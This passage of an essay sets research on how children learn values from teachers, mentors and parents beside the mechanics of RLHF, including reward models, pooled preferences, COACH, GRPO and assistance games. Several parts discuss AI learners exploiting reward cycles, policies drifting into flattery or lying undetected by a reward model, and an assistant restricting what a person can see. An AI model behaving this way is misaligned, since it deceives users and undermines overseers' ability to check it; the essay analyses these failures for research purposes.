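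Studies elsewhere found closely similar results. *A teacher who knows me* (Hill and Jones, 2018) found small but statistically significant gains in North Carolina's elementary schools, largest for minority pupils. *The Benefits of Students Staying with the Same Teacher for Two Years* (Marshall, 2019) reports that only 3% of pupils there had the same teacher for a second year. *A familiar face* (Hwang, Kisida and Koedel, 2021) found gains in maths and English in Indiana. The practice is common in Chile, where 58% of the eighth-grade cases examined in *Let's stay together* (Albornoz, Contreras and Upward) were repeat matches. That paper again puts the benefit at about 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to improving teacher quality by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

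Albornoz and colleagues addressed the selection problem by using Chile's legal retirement age. Many teachers leave when they reach it, so a pupil whose teacher has just passed that age is more likely to get a new one, regardless of how well the class was going. Comparing pupils whose teachers were on either side of the threshold gave a larger but less precise estimate, which suggests that the 0.02 was not inflated by teachers and pupils who got on well choosing to stay together. Classes with more repeat matches also had better attendance, and their teachers reported better behaviour and had higher expectations of their pupils.

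It is less clear why a second year helps. Teachers who loop say they save the first weeks of term because they don't have to find out what each child can read or explain the classroom rules again. Wedenoja and colleagues suggest that teachers learn about particular pupils and pupils learn about particular teachers, but acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. Personal bonds may not fully explain the benefit, since pupils new to a teacher also did slightly better when at least half of their classmates had been taught by her before. Iasevoli (2018) reports the same for North Carolina. These newcomers may have gained from time the teacher no longer needed to spend on the others, or from classmates who already knew how her classroom worked.

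Looping also has a drawback, since a pupil with a weak teacher has her for two years. The 0.02 standard deviations are the benefit of a second year with the same teacher over a first year with a new one. Pupils in both groups had a teacher who knew their names by October, so we can learn very little from the figure about the difference between a teacher who stays for a year and a rater who stays for four minutes. The Baby Homes are a closer comparison for that.

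### Mentors who stay and mentors who leave

Big Brothers Big Sisters, a charity that pairs young people with adult volunteers, provides evidence on relationships that end. In *The Test of Time*, Grossman and Rhodes (2002) studied 1,138 applicants, with an average age of 12, who had been randomly assigned to get a mentor or join a control group. Eighteen months later, young people whose match had lasted a year or longer reported the most improvements. Those with shorter matches reported fewer, and those whose match had ended very quickly reported getting worse on several measures. *Unpacking Community-Based Youth Mentoring Relationships*, a 2021 review, reports that matches ending within three months were associated with drops in self-worth and in how capable the young people felt at school. According to the review, between 34% and 50% of matches end early.

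The lottery determined who got a mentor but not how long the mentor stayed. In *Mentoring Relationship Closures in Big Brothers Big Sisters Community Mentoring Programs*, a study of 569 young people, those with behavioural difficulties were more likely to lose their mentor early. A bad year at home could both drive the volunteer away and lower the child's opinion of herself, even if neither of these caused the other. Hawk and colleagues mention the same problem in foster care, where difficult behaviour is both a cause and a result of moving between families.

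Research on school-based mentoring offers related evidence about replacing one teacher with another. *The Test of Time in School-Based Mentoring* (Grossman, Chan and colleagues, 2011) analysed a randomized trial with 1,139 pupils. Those who kept their mentor to the end of the school year improved academically, and those whose match ended early showed no effect. Those who lost a mentor and then got a new one did worse than if they had never had one. If the new mentor caused the harm, time with one mentor cannot simply be replaced by time with another, and starting again with a stranger can be worse than stopping. But these pupils had also lost their first mentor, and they may have differed from the others before that happened.

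None of these studies measured internalized values. The Battelle scales cover skills, and test scores measure knowledge. Fewer suspensions could mean that pupils care more about other people or that they have learned what this teacher will notice. The closest finding to a moral outcome comes from the first mentoring trial, where young people with mentors lied less to their parents, according to Blueprints, a register of evaluated youth programmes. That is an effect of having a mentor, with no separate finding about how long the mentor stayed. No study in this literature left children alone with forbidden toys, as Kochanska did, to see whether they followed the rule when unwatched. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that frequent changes of caregiver are probably bad for young children's social development and that a second year with a schoolteacher helps a little.

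### One person, asked the same question ten times

If a developer replaced its crowd of raters with one person who stayed, it should immediately gain one of the four benefits of continuity, a consistent standard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected data in *Moral Change or Noise?* that can be used to check this.

Their participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 such comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, so that people wouldn't recognize them. Keeping the same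 people was difficult. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

The 404 people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34% to 38% of the time. That figure is below 50% because one side usually comes up more often than the other over six or ten tosses. On the hardest comparisons, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

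A developer needs to know whether these people changed their minds or merely wavered. A participant who favoured parents in the first session and people who had waited a long time in the fifth may have thought it over, in which case the developer should use her later answers, or she may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how steady their answers were and how steadily they seemed to weigh the eight facts. The 147 who were steady on both counts relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or were saving effort. Another 55 gave unsteady answers but weighed the facts fairly steadily. The 153 who were unsteady on both counts kept changing which facts they relied on. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why any individual changed, and that developers also need people's reasons.

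They also argue that the instability isn't random, since people were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same pattern for a person whose values never change. Her choice becomes less certain as the two patients' scores get closer. Better evidence of real change comes from models that the researchers trained on one session's answers and tested on later ones. For the 153 least steady people, these models made more mistakes the later the session was, in three of four tests. Random noise would make a person hard to predict, but the mistakes wouldn't increase over time unless the noise did too. The trend was smaller for everybody else.

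Ordinary preference training can't distinguish someone who changes her mind from someone who chooses at random. One participant might pick patient A the first five times she sees a comparison and B the next five, while another picks at random and also ends up with five of each. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for time, so it fits both with a probability of 0.5 and equal scores, even though the first participant now firmly prefers B.

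The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions over two weeks, so months of paid work with guidelines might produce steadier answers, or more real changes of mind. Parents waver too, but a father who has become stricter about white lies can tell his daughter that he has changed his mind and why, so she can discount what he said before. If a rater submits only verdicts, her old ones stay in the data with the same weight as her new ones.

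### What a fixed reward model can supply

In basic RLHF, a reward model rather than a person stays with the learner. Developers usually freeze the reward model's parameters for a whole training run, during which it may score millions of answers. The learner therefore literally has the same teacher throughout, and one can ask which of the four benefits this continuity brings.

It does supply a consistent standard, more reliably than any of the kidney participants did. The same answer to the same prompt gets the same score on the first day and the last. But this is consistency in responding to an output, which isn't quite what a consistent parent offers. The father cared about honesty throughout, but he responded to one lie with a dry toothbrush and to another with a tube of glue.

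Because the reward model stays the same, it also can't be accountable for its earlier advice. If it scores flattery too highly, the policy becomes more flattering and the reward model keeps giving it high scores. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid learner went round in circles for this reason. A person who had praised a child into such a habit would eventually notice and stop. In model training, it is the developers who can notice, and accountability depends on them intervening, for example by halting the run or collecting fresh comparisons on the new outputs.

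Nothing in the policy's training corresponds to attachment. A developer could swap in another reward model with identical scores without changing what the policy learns, just as the grid learner's caregiver could be replaced. If attachment mainly makes a child willing to be influenced, a model may not need it, since a model can't decline an update. Warmth may contribute to conscience in other ways, but that would need separate evidence.

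A reward model receives a prompt and an answer but no information about the pupil that produced it. It penalizes a lie the same whether it is the policy's first in a month or its thousandth that day. The only trace of the learner's past in the training objective is the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, and that penalty depends only on how much more or less likely an answer has become. It can't distinguish a policy that has stopped lying from one that has learned to lie in a way the reward model doesn't catch, a difference that a teacher who knew her pupil would want to know about.

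## A teacher who keeps track of what the pupil can do

In book 11 of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his circle, a pupil called Zilu asks whether he should put what he hears into practice at once. Confucius tells him not to, since he has a father and elder brothers to consult. Another pupil, Ran You, asks the same question, and Confucius tells him to act at once. Gongxi Hua, who has heard both answers, is puzzled and asks why they differ. In James Legge's translation, which Standard Ebooks publishes online, Confucius replies that he urged Ran You forward because Ran You is "retiring and slow", and held Zilu back because Zilu has more than his share of energy.

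Confucius hadn't changed his mind about how promptly people should act. He wanted both pupils to end up acting with about the same promptness, but one started out too quick to act and the other too slow.

Suppose a developer recorded these verdicts as preference data, with "acts at once" and "consults his family first" as the two options. Raters thinking of Ran You choose the first and raters thinking of Zilu choose the second, but nobody records which pupil they had in mind. If the two pupils come up equally often, the verdicts split 50/50 and the reward model gives both options the same score, as happened with the kidney participant who changed her mind halfway. Yet Confucius was never in doubt about either pupil. Collecting 10,000 more verdicts in the same way would only make it more certain that the scores are equal.

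The developer could solve this by describing the pupil as hasty or timid in the prompt given to the reward model. That works when the user is the one who needs the advice. In training, though, the pupil is the model itself, and prompts don't normally describe the model's own habits. A model might answer everything rashly in March, like Zilu, and by June training might have made it hedge every sentence, like Ran You. If raters correct rashness in March and hedging in June, their corrections can cancel out in the pooled data.

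Confucius avoided this by estimating what each pupil could do and choosing his answer accordingly. Such an estimate needn't take years, since a good tutor starts forming one in the first few minutes.

### Help that follows the child's last move

Much of the evidence that such estimates help comes from small children building a wooden pyramid. *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, made "scaffolding" a common word in education. It describes how one tutor helped 30 children, ten each aged three, four and five, build the pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. She saw each child separately, let them do as much as possible alone, and stepped in according to what they had just managed or failed to do. She spent much of her time with the three-year-olds keeping them interested, and mostly prompted and corrected the four-year-olds in words. The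 five-year-olds mainly wanted her to check their work.

That study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that fitting the help to the child made a difference. Wood and David Middleton had looked for such a difference in *A Study of Assisted Problem-Solving* (1975), in which 12 mothers taught their own young children a similar construction task. The researchers sorted the mothers' help into five levels, from general encouragement up to demonstrating the step. They then checked how consistently each mother gave more help after a failure and less after a success, a pattern psychologists call contingent tutoring. The children of the more consistent mothers were better at building the pyramid on their own afterwards.

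Among the 12 pairs, the children's ability could easily have affected the teaching rather than the reverse, because a quick and attentive child is easier to teach contingently. Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton therefore ran an experiment in 1978 in which one trained tutor used four methods with different small groups of children. She taught some contingently, only demonstrated to others, only talked to others, and with the rest switched between talking and demonstrating regardless of how they were doing. The contingently taught children did best when they later worked alone. The tutor knew which method she was using, so her enthusiasm may have varied with the method.

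Closely fitting help to the pupil doesn't always work best in a classroom. In *The Effects of Scaffolding in the Classroom*, Janneke van de Pol and colleagues (2015) studied 30 secondary-school teachers and 768 pupils. Closely fitted help led to better results when pupils then worked alone for a long time, but loosely fitted help did better when the teacher came back often. One possible reason is that a teacher needs to ask several questions to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a pupil who has to answer them every few minutes gets little done.

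The tutors in the pyramid experiments were near-strangers who saw each child briefly, so keeping track of what a pupil can do can help even without a lasting relationship. Continuity may matter more for moral teaching, because motives take longer to see than a block that doesn't fit, which anyone can spot. The father of the six-year-old could see that her toothbrush was dry, but he had to guess that she lied because she expected shouting, and it took him more than one lie to do so.

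### Praise as a message

A parent who gives a toddler a sweet for using the toilet may want to make using the toilet worthwhile, or to tell him that he did the right thing. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that tested which of these aims people have when they teach.

The experiment needed a task in which the two intentions call for different feedback. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner by walking up two tiles and then right two. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

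Someone who uses treats as messages will reward every correct step, and a dog that wants as many treats as possible can exploit this. It walks up twice and right once for three rewards, goes down through the garden for two punishments, and steps left onto its starting tile for a fourth reward, because leaving the garden is correct. If each reward adds one point and each punishment subtracts one, the dog gains two points per loop and can repeat it forever without entering the house. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. Similarly, a child could start breaking things just to confess if her father thanked her warmly enough for owning up. Someone who uses treats as incentives has to prevent such cycles, for instance by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house.

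In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback to 24 dogs that took one step apiece. Thirty-six of the people created at least one positive reward cycle, judging by their own answers about which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would like. The round trip through the garden earned 1.20 points on average. Sixteen people rewarded almost any step on the path, even backwards, which fits neither intention neatly. The researchers then gave 40 new people a scale of purely physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 others a scale of scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created cycles, and in the second 35 did, so people used even electric shocks as messages.

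The next experiments, which followed one dog over several days, bear most directly on pupil modelling. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of what the participants did. At the end of each day, 37 people rated its ability, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true skill. They were less accurate about how much it had improved since the previous day (0.44). They also gave smaller rewards as the dog got better, although another group of 41 people were still rewarding the steps along the path after the dog had done everything right for seven days.

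In the last three experiments, with 540 participants in all, the dog actually learned from the feedback. Some participants taught a program that treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted, while others taught one that tried to collect as much reward as possible. Both kinds of program learned to keep to the path, but only the first kind consistently went into the house. Many of the second kind walked back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers didn't cut the rewards in response, and in two of the experiments they gave some of these learners slightly more. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet made little difference.

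People are therefore good at estimating how well a pupil performs, at least in a task with nine tiles, but much worse at noticing how the pupil takes their feedback. This can make a teacher fail even when they judge the pupil's performance correctly.

The distinction also bears on internalization. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. He doesn't care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. If he had written them only for the praise, he would have stopped when the praise did, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary grid learner stopped going to the green square. Treating the praise as information about good writing gives him a reason to go on. The example isn't data, but it illustrates why feedback from someone who means to teach might have a longer-lasting effect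 than a reward.

Pupils also form a view of what the teacher knows about them. Ho and colleagues cite research by Meyer and others on a "praise/criticism paradox". Learners welcomed praise and disliked criticism when they believed that a teacher didn't know their ability. If they believed the teacher did know it, praise could seem insulting and criticism encouraging, presumably because a teacher who expects little praises small successes. A model trained on pooled verdicts can't make this inference, because the data don't record what any rater thought the model could do.

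RLHF uses feedback in both ways, as evidence when the reward model learns from raters' judgments and as reward when the policy learns from the scores. The difference may not matter much when a model gives a single answer to a prompt, since Ho and colleagues point out that we can't tell the two uses apart when a learner chooses only one action. It could matter when a model is scored on each step of a long task, because the model might repeat well-scored steps instead of finishing.

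### Feedback that depends on what the pupil does now

Most early programs for learning from a human trainer assumed that the trainer's response to an action depended only on the action and the goal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that this is wrong in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones, and told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at it. For the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided the green but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog made the detour.

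Participants therefore responded to the same step from dogs with different histories. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Tiredness might weaken a trainer's feedback, but it wouldn't turn praise into criticism. This kind of feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on what the learner currently tends to do.

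MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is how well things turn out on average if the learner takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V(s) is how well they turn out on average if it acts as usual from the start. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation.

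The advantage correctly predicts praise for the formerly bad dog and criticism for the formerly good one. It fits the alright dog less well. That dog always makes the detour, so making it again has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. Perhaps they expected the dog to improve and punished it when it didn't.

The researchers built an algorithm on this idea called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In its simplest form, each piece of feedback changes the learner's parameters θ by

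Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

where f is the trainer's feedback, π(s,a) is the probability that the learner takes this action in this situation, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. The number α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. A standard algorithm would have to estimate the advantage from experience, but COACH uses the trainer's feedback in its place.

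MacGlashan and colleagues argue that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the learner improves until no small change would help it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that this guarantee was too broad, because the original algorithm ignored how much less later rewards should count and so could settle on inferior behaviour. They proved that a corrected version converges, assuming consistent feedback.

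One of the COACH researchers also trained a small wheeled robot to do five things with a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away from it. Each took less than two minutes to train. They compared COACH with an older program, TAMER, which stores feedback as an estimate of how good an action is. The trainer rewarded TAMER many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, and separately taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one small reward. This lowered its estimate for staying still, so it drove off.

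People normally praise pupils less for things they have already learned. The father will stop thanking his daughter for brushing her teeth once it is a habit. TAMER's estimates fall when praise tapers off, whereas under COACH even faint praise strengthens the behaviour.

### The same answer for two pupils

Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The model can flatter the user (worth 2), tell the truth curtly (worth 4), or tell the truth kindly (worth 10). Since the model gives only one answer, Q is the value of that answer.

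A pupil that flatters 80% of the time and is curt 20% of the time averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. Curt truth is above that average, so it earns 4 − 2.4 = +1.6. A pupil that is curt half the time and kind half the time averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so the same curt truth earns 4 − 7 = −3.

| Answer | Value | Feedback to the pupil who mostly flatters | Feedback to the pupil who is often kind |
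|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 2 | −0.4 | −5 |
| Curt truth | 4 | +1.6 | −3 |
| Kind truth | 10 | +7.6 | +3 |

The six-year-old's father likewise had to correct her blunt remark about her friend's drawing, but the same bluntness would have been progress in the week of the toothbrush.

Pooling such feedback without recording which pupil gave each answer can reverse the teacher's preferences. Suppose raters score 100 answers from each of two pupils. The first pupil gives 80 flattering answers, which score −0.4 each, and 20 curtly truthful ones, which score +1.6 each. The second pupil gives 50 curtly truthful answers, which score −3 each. Curt truth then averages about −1.7, so the pooled scores rank it below flattery, although the teacher preferred it to flattery for both pupils.

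Pairwise comparisons avoid this because they depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Curt truth scores higher than flattery by 1.6 − (−0.4) = 2 for the pupil who mostly flatters, and by −3 − (−5) = 2 for the other pupil. The pupil's average, V(s), cancels because it is subtracted from both scores. With these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the rater prefers curt truth, whichever pupil wrote the answers. The ranking of kind truth, curt truth and flattery is also the same for both pupils, so a developer can safely pool the verdicts.

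This loses the pacing, though. The verdict that curt truth is better than flattery stays the same whether the pupil has just made progress or slipped back, so it gives no basis for praising curt truth this month and discouraging it the next.

The learning algorithm can restore some of the pacing without a teacher who knows the pupil. Many algorithms compare each answer's score with an average for the current model. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and rescales the result. Subtracting the mean from the fixed values 2, 4 and 10 produces the feedback in the table, apart from chance variation in the sample.

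But the algorithm can only strengthen answers that the model actually gives. The pupil who mostly flatters never tells the truth kindly, so it never receives the +7.6. Training makes it tell the truth curtly more and more often, until it always does. Its average is then 4, so curt truth earns zero and learning stops well short of 10. At that point, the pyramid tutor would have shown the child the next step. A developer can do the same by adding examples of truth told kindly, but first a person, or another model that looks for such failures, has to notice that the pupil is stuck.

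Confucius's two answers don't fit this example because he reversed the ranking, telling Zilu to consult before acting and Ran You to act at once. Subtracting each pupil's average could not produce that reversal. Confucius was correcting his pupils, and the right direction for a correction depends on where the pupil stands. Pooled comparisons therefore work for pupils at different points toward the same goal, but can fail when pupils err in opposite directions and raters try to correct them.

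Anonymity offers some protection against overcorrection, because a rater who knows nothing about the model can only judge the two answers on their merits. If she had seen it refuse harmless requests all week, she might start to prefer any answer that complies, even a careless one. This would help the model at first, but her ratings might stay in the data after it has become too compliant.

### When person and machine model each other

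In assistance games, the learner models the teacher too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both therefore gain when the person behaves in ways that inform the machine and the machine works out what the person wants, and how well each does this depends on how accurately it models the other.

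Such games are hard to solve, and for years researchers could solve only very small ones. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues took on a much larger one, set in the block-building game Minecraft. A person has a building in mind, and the assistant helps without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings it is. Their program learned to predict the person's actions and the reward, and used these predictions to plan while still uncertain about the goal. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by ordinary reinforcement learning, and people finished buildings in fewer actions with its help.

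In such a game, someone who knocks down a wall the assistant has just built gives it information without rating anything. This interaction is more like the one between the father and daughter than a contractor comparing two answers on a screen is. But the assistant learns what this person wants built today, which isn't a value it should carry over to the next person.

Modelling each other doesn't guarantee openness either. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Scott Emmons and colleagues proved that when each side sees only part of the situation, even an ideal assistant may have to restrict what the person can see. If the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may restrict their view to find out what they prefer. It no longer has that reason if the person can tell it their preferences directly.

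A machine can also be wrong to assume that a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that watches someone cross a park and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a "literal" person, who just wants to get across, is equally likely to choose grass or pavement, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass.

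Suppose the robot initially considers both rules equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. This certainty is unjustified if she was only crossing the park. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher literally, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

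Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the teaching one, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each. If U is the payoff, then

U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as literal behaviour when the robot takes people literally. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. So of the two mismatched pairs, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching from a literal person.

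They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour could be safe or carry a penalty. Half the instructions mentioned only the person's own score, while the other half promised a bonus based on how well a learner would score after watching them. As predicted, wrongly assuming that people were teaching did more damage than wrongly assuming they were not. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could have been due to chance.

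Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways, and some hardly teach at all. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the pedagogic model fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the one using the literal model barely changed. But this wasn't enough to explain the result with real people, and giving the robot a model that predicted their behaviour better didn't improve its inferences.

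Standard reward models are literal in this sense. They treat a verdict as a noisy report of which answer is better and don't account for raters who are trying to steer the model. Milli and Dragan's results suggest this is the safer assumption, given how much raters vary. But their proof applies only when a rater's teaching helps the learner that receives it, and a rater whose verdicts are pooled with others' can't know which version of the model that will be.

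## Trust in the teacher and warmth between teacher and pupil

Trust here means taking what a teacher says as true or right, and warmth means the affection between teacher and pupil that makes the pupil want to cooperate. A pupil can have one without the other. The six-year-old can believe her father when he tells her that lies hurt people and still not feel like doing what he asks, or she can want to please him while privately thinking he is wrong. In Kelman's experiment, the credible speaker relied on trust and the attractive one on something closer to warmth.

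Children often feel trust and warmth toward the same person, but *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal* reports an experiment that separated the two. People introduced as a zookeeper or a maternal figure told sixty children good or bad things about an Australian marsupial, which was really a stuffed toy hidden in a crate. Younger children tended to say the zookeeper was right, but they touched the animal more readily when the maternal figure had spoken well of it. A teacher of honesty needs both responses, because a child who has broken a lamp must believe that owning up is right and then risk doing it.

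### Whom children believe

Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested whether 61 children aged three to five believed a teacher because they knew her or because she was usually right. The children watched films in which two teachers gave conflicting names for odd pieces of hardware, such as "yiff" and "zazz" for a toilet flapper. Each child knew one of the teachers from school and had never been taught by the other. Each teacher was the familiar one for about half the children, so a nicer face or voice couldn't explain a general preference for the familiar teacher.

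For each object, the child chose whom to ask and, after hearing both answers, which to accept. Children also answered similar questions about what objects were for. Overall, they chose the familiar teacher 68% of the time at age three, 64% at four and 78% at five.

In the next film, the teachers named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. One got all four right and the other got all four wrong, calling the spoon a duck, for example. Every child knew the correct names. Half the children saw the familiar teacher make the mistakes, and the other half saw the unfamiliar teacher make them. The children then saw more unfamiliar pieces of hardware. The table shows how often they chose to ask the familiar teacher for a name.

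| Age | Before the naming film | After she got everything right | After she got everything wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 60% | 93% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 90% | 20% |

The three-year-olds hardly reacted to whether the familiar teacher had been right or wrong. The four-year-olds strongly favoured her after she had been right, and trusted her less after she had made mistakes, though that drop was small enough to be chance. The five-year-olds preferred a stranger after the familiar teacher got four words wrong. Each figure in the last two columns comes from only 10 or 11 children, but the difference among the five-year-olds is far too large for that to matter much.

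Younger children had noticed the mistakes. Straight after the film, three-year-olds who had seen their own teacher fail correctly answered 67% of the questions about who had done well. After a few minutes and four objects, they answered only 27% correctly. About half of the children who had seen their own teacher go wrong also excused her, saying she was "just pretending", compared with about a quarter of those who had seen the stranger go wrong.

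The teachers of the three- and four-year-olds rated their relationship with each child on 15 statements about closeness and conflict. Neither rating predicted whom the child asked or believed. This is weak evidence that children's trust depends on familiarity and not affection, because the ratings left little to compare. Corriveau and Harris point out that neither teacher described a distant relationship with any child. They also cite preliminary results on children whose attachment to their mothers was assessed at 14 months. At four and five, the children who had been securely attached or ambivalent as infants preferred their mother's word to a stranger's, but those who had been avoidant did not. All of these children had spent years with their mothers, so familiarity alone can't produce the preference.

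The researchers therefore think that repeated pleasant contact makes someone an attractive source. They mention an experiment by Olivier Mascaro in which three- to five-year-olds were more likely to believe a puppet that had stroked the experimenter than one that had hit him. Margoni (2024), however, describes a task in which school-age children trusted helpful characters more than obstructive ones, but preschoolers didn't.

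If warmth does increase trust, pupils are receptive to a friendly teacher before she has shown that she is reliable, much as Kelman's listeners were receptive to a speaker who had been introduced as credible. From about age five, though, a poor record can quickly cancel that advantage.

An adult's accuracy also affects what children are willing to do. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* describes a field test on school grounds with three- to six-year-olds. In its first experiment, children were less willing to go off with an unfamiliar woman if she had told them things they knew were false.

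### When the claim is a moral one

A five-year-old knows what a spoon is, so she can tell when a teacher misnames one, but she can catch a teacher's moral mistake only if she already has a moral view of her own.

Young children do have such views, and adults can shift them. Han and Harris (2017), in *The Role of Adult Testimony in Children's Moral Decision Making*, asked 124 three- to five-year-olds whether unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing were permissible. The children judged correctly on their own, but at every age they were swayed when either one adult or three adults claimed the opposite. Rottman et al. (2017) tested seven-year-olds on acts that seemed to harm nobody. After an adult spoke against such an act, children were more likely to call it wrong. They often said it was wrong because it would hurt someone, which wasn't the reason the adult had given.

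Neither experiment varied how well the child knew the adult, so neither extends the earlier comparison of familiar and unfamiliar teachers to moral claims. They do show that an adult can pass on a moral verdict to a child without any closer relationship. However, the seven-year-olds hadn't picked up the adult's reason, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who has always eaten meat and now wonders whether it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and she believes him. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but his verdict doesn't give her an understanding of why. For Hills, that understanding is the ability to follow an explanation, give it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case with different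 details. Hills thinks we should want such understanding because it lets us justify ourselves to other people and do what is right for the reasons that make it right.

In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, Karen Jones (1999) defends taking someone's word on moral questions. Her example is Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative that votes on new members. He sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at spotting them, and the women in the house sometimes object to candidates who seem fine to him. Peter learns to rely on their judgment. If he insisted on seeing the problem for himself, he would keep voting for people who make his housemates miserable. Relying on others this way isn't lazy, because he has to work out whose judgment deserves trust and on what subjects.

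The two positions are closer than they appear, since Hills allows that testimony can give knowledge, and Peter would presumably be better off if he could see what the women see. They differ on whether relying on others is a respectable way to live or a stopgap. For a child, the stopgap may be unavoidable. The father can tell his daughter not to blame her brother long before she could explain why blaming him is unfair.

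A preference comparison conveys little beyond the verdict itself. But Hills's argument concerns a single verdict, and a reward model learns from many thousands. Suppose Eleanor's friend also told her that leather and fur were wrong. She might work out that he cares about the suffering of animals. But the same verdicts would fit a rule against using dead animals, so she would need his opinion on wool from badly treated sheep to tell the two apart. A large collection of verdicts can therefore convey a reason that no single verdict contains, but only if it includes cases where the possible reasons lead to different verdicts. A friend who was listening to Eleanor would notice which of these cases she had missed.

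Testing for the last of Hills's abilities is like testing a model in a new situation, except that the changed details must also alter what is right. A good explanation would be weaker evidence, since chatbots can learn to explain moral verdicts from human writing alone.

A reward model that learns from unlabelled verdicts can't use Peter's solution, which depends on knowing who is speaking. Some psychologists would add that Peter's trust doesn't rest only on his housemates' record. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* contrasts the view of trust as an inference from evidence with the view that being addressed by someone is itself a reason to trust them. If a friend tells you something, doubting it has a drawback that doubting a printed notice doesn't. A rater who clicks on the better answer isn't addressing the model in this way.

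### What warm relationships predict

Grazyna Kochanska, whose toy-shelf experiments tested what children do unwatched, has spent much of her career studying warmth. She uses the term "mutually responsive orientation" for a relationship in which parent and child cooperate readily and enjoy each other's company. *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, a review of measures, describes how her group scores it. Coders watch up to two hours of video of a parent and baby having a snack, playing, having bath time or opening a present. They give the pair a joint rating from 1 to 5 on each of 17 items covering shared routines, communication, cooperation and emotional mood.

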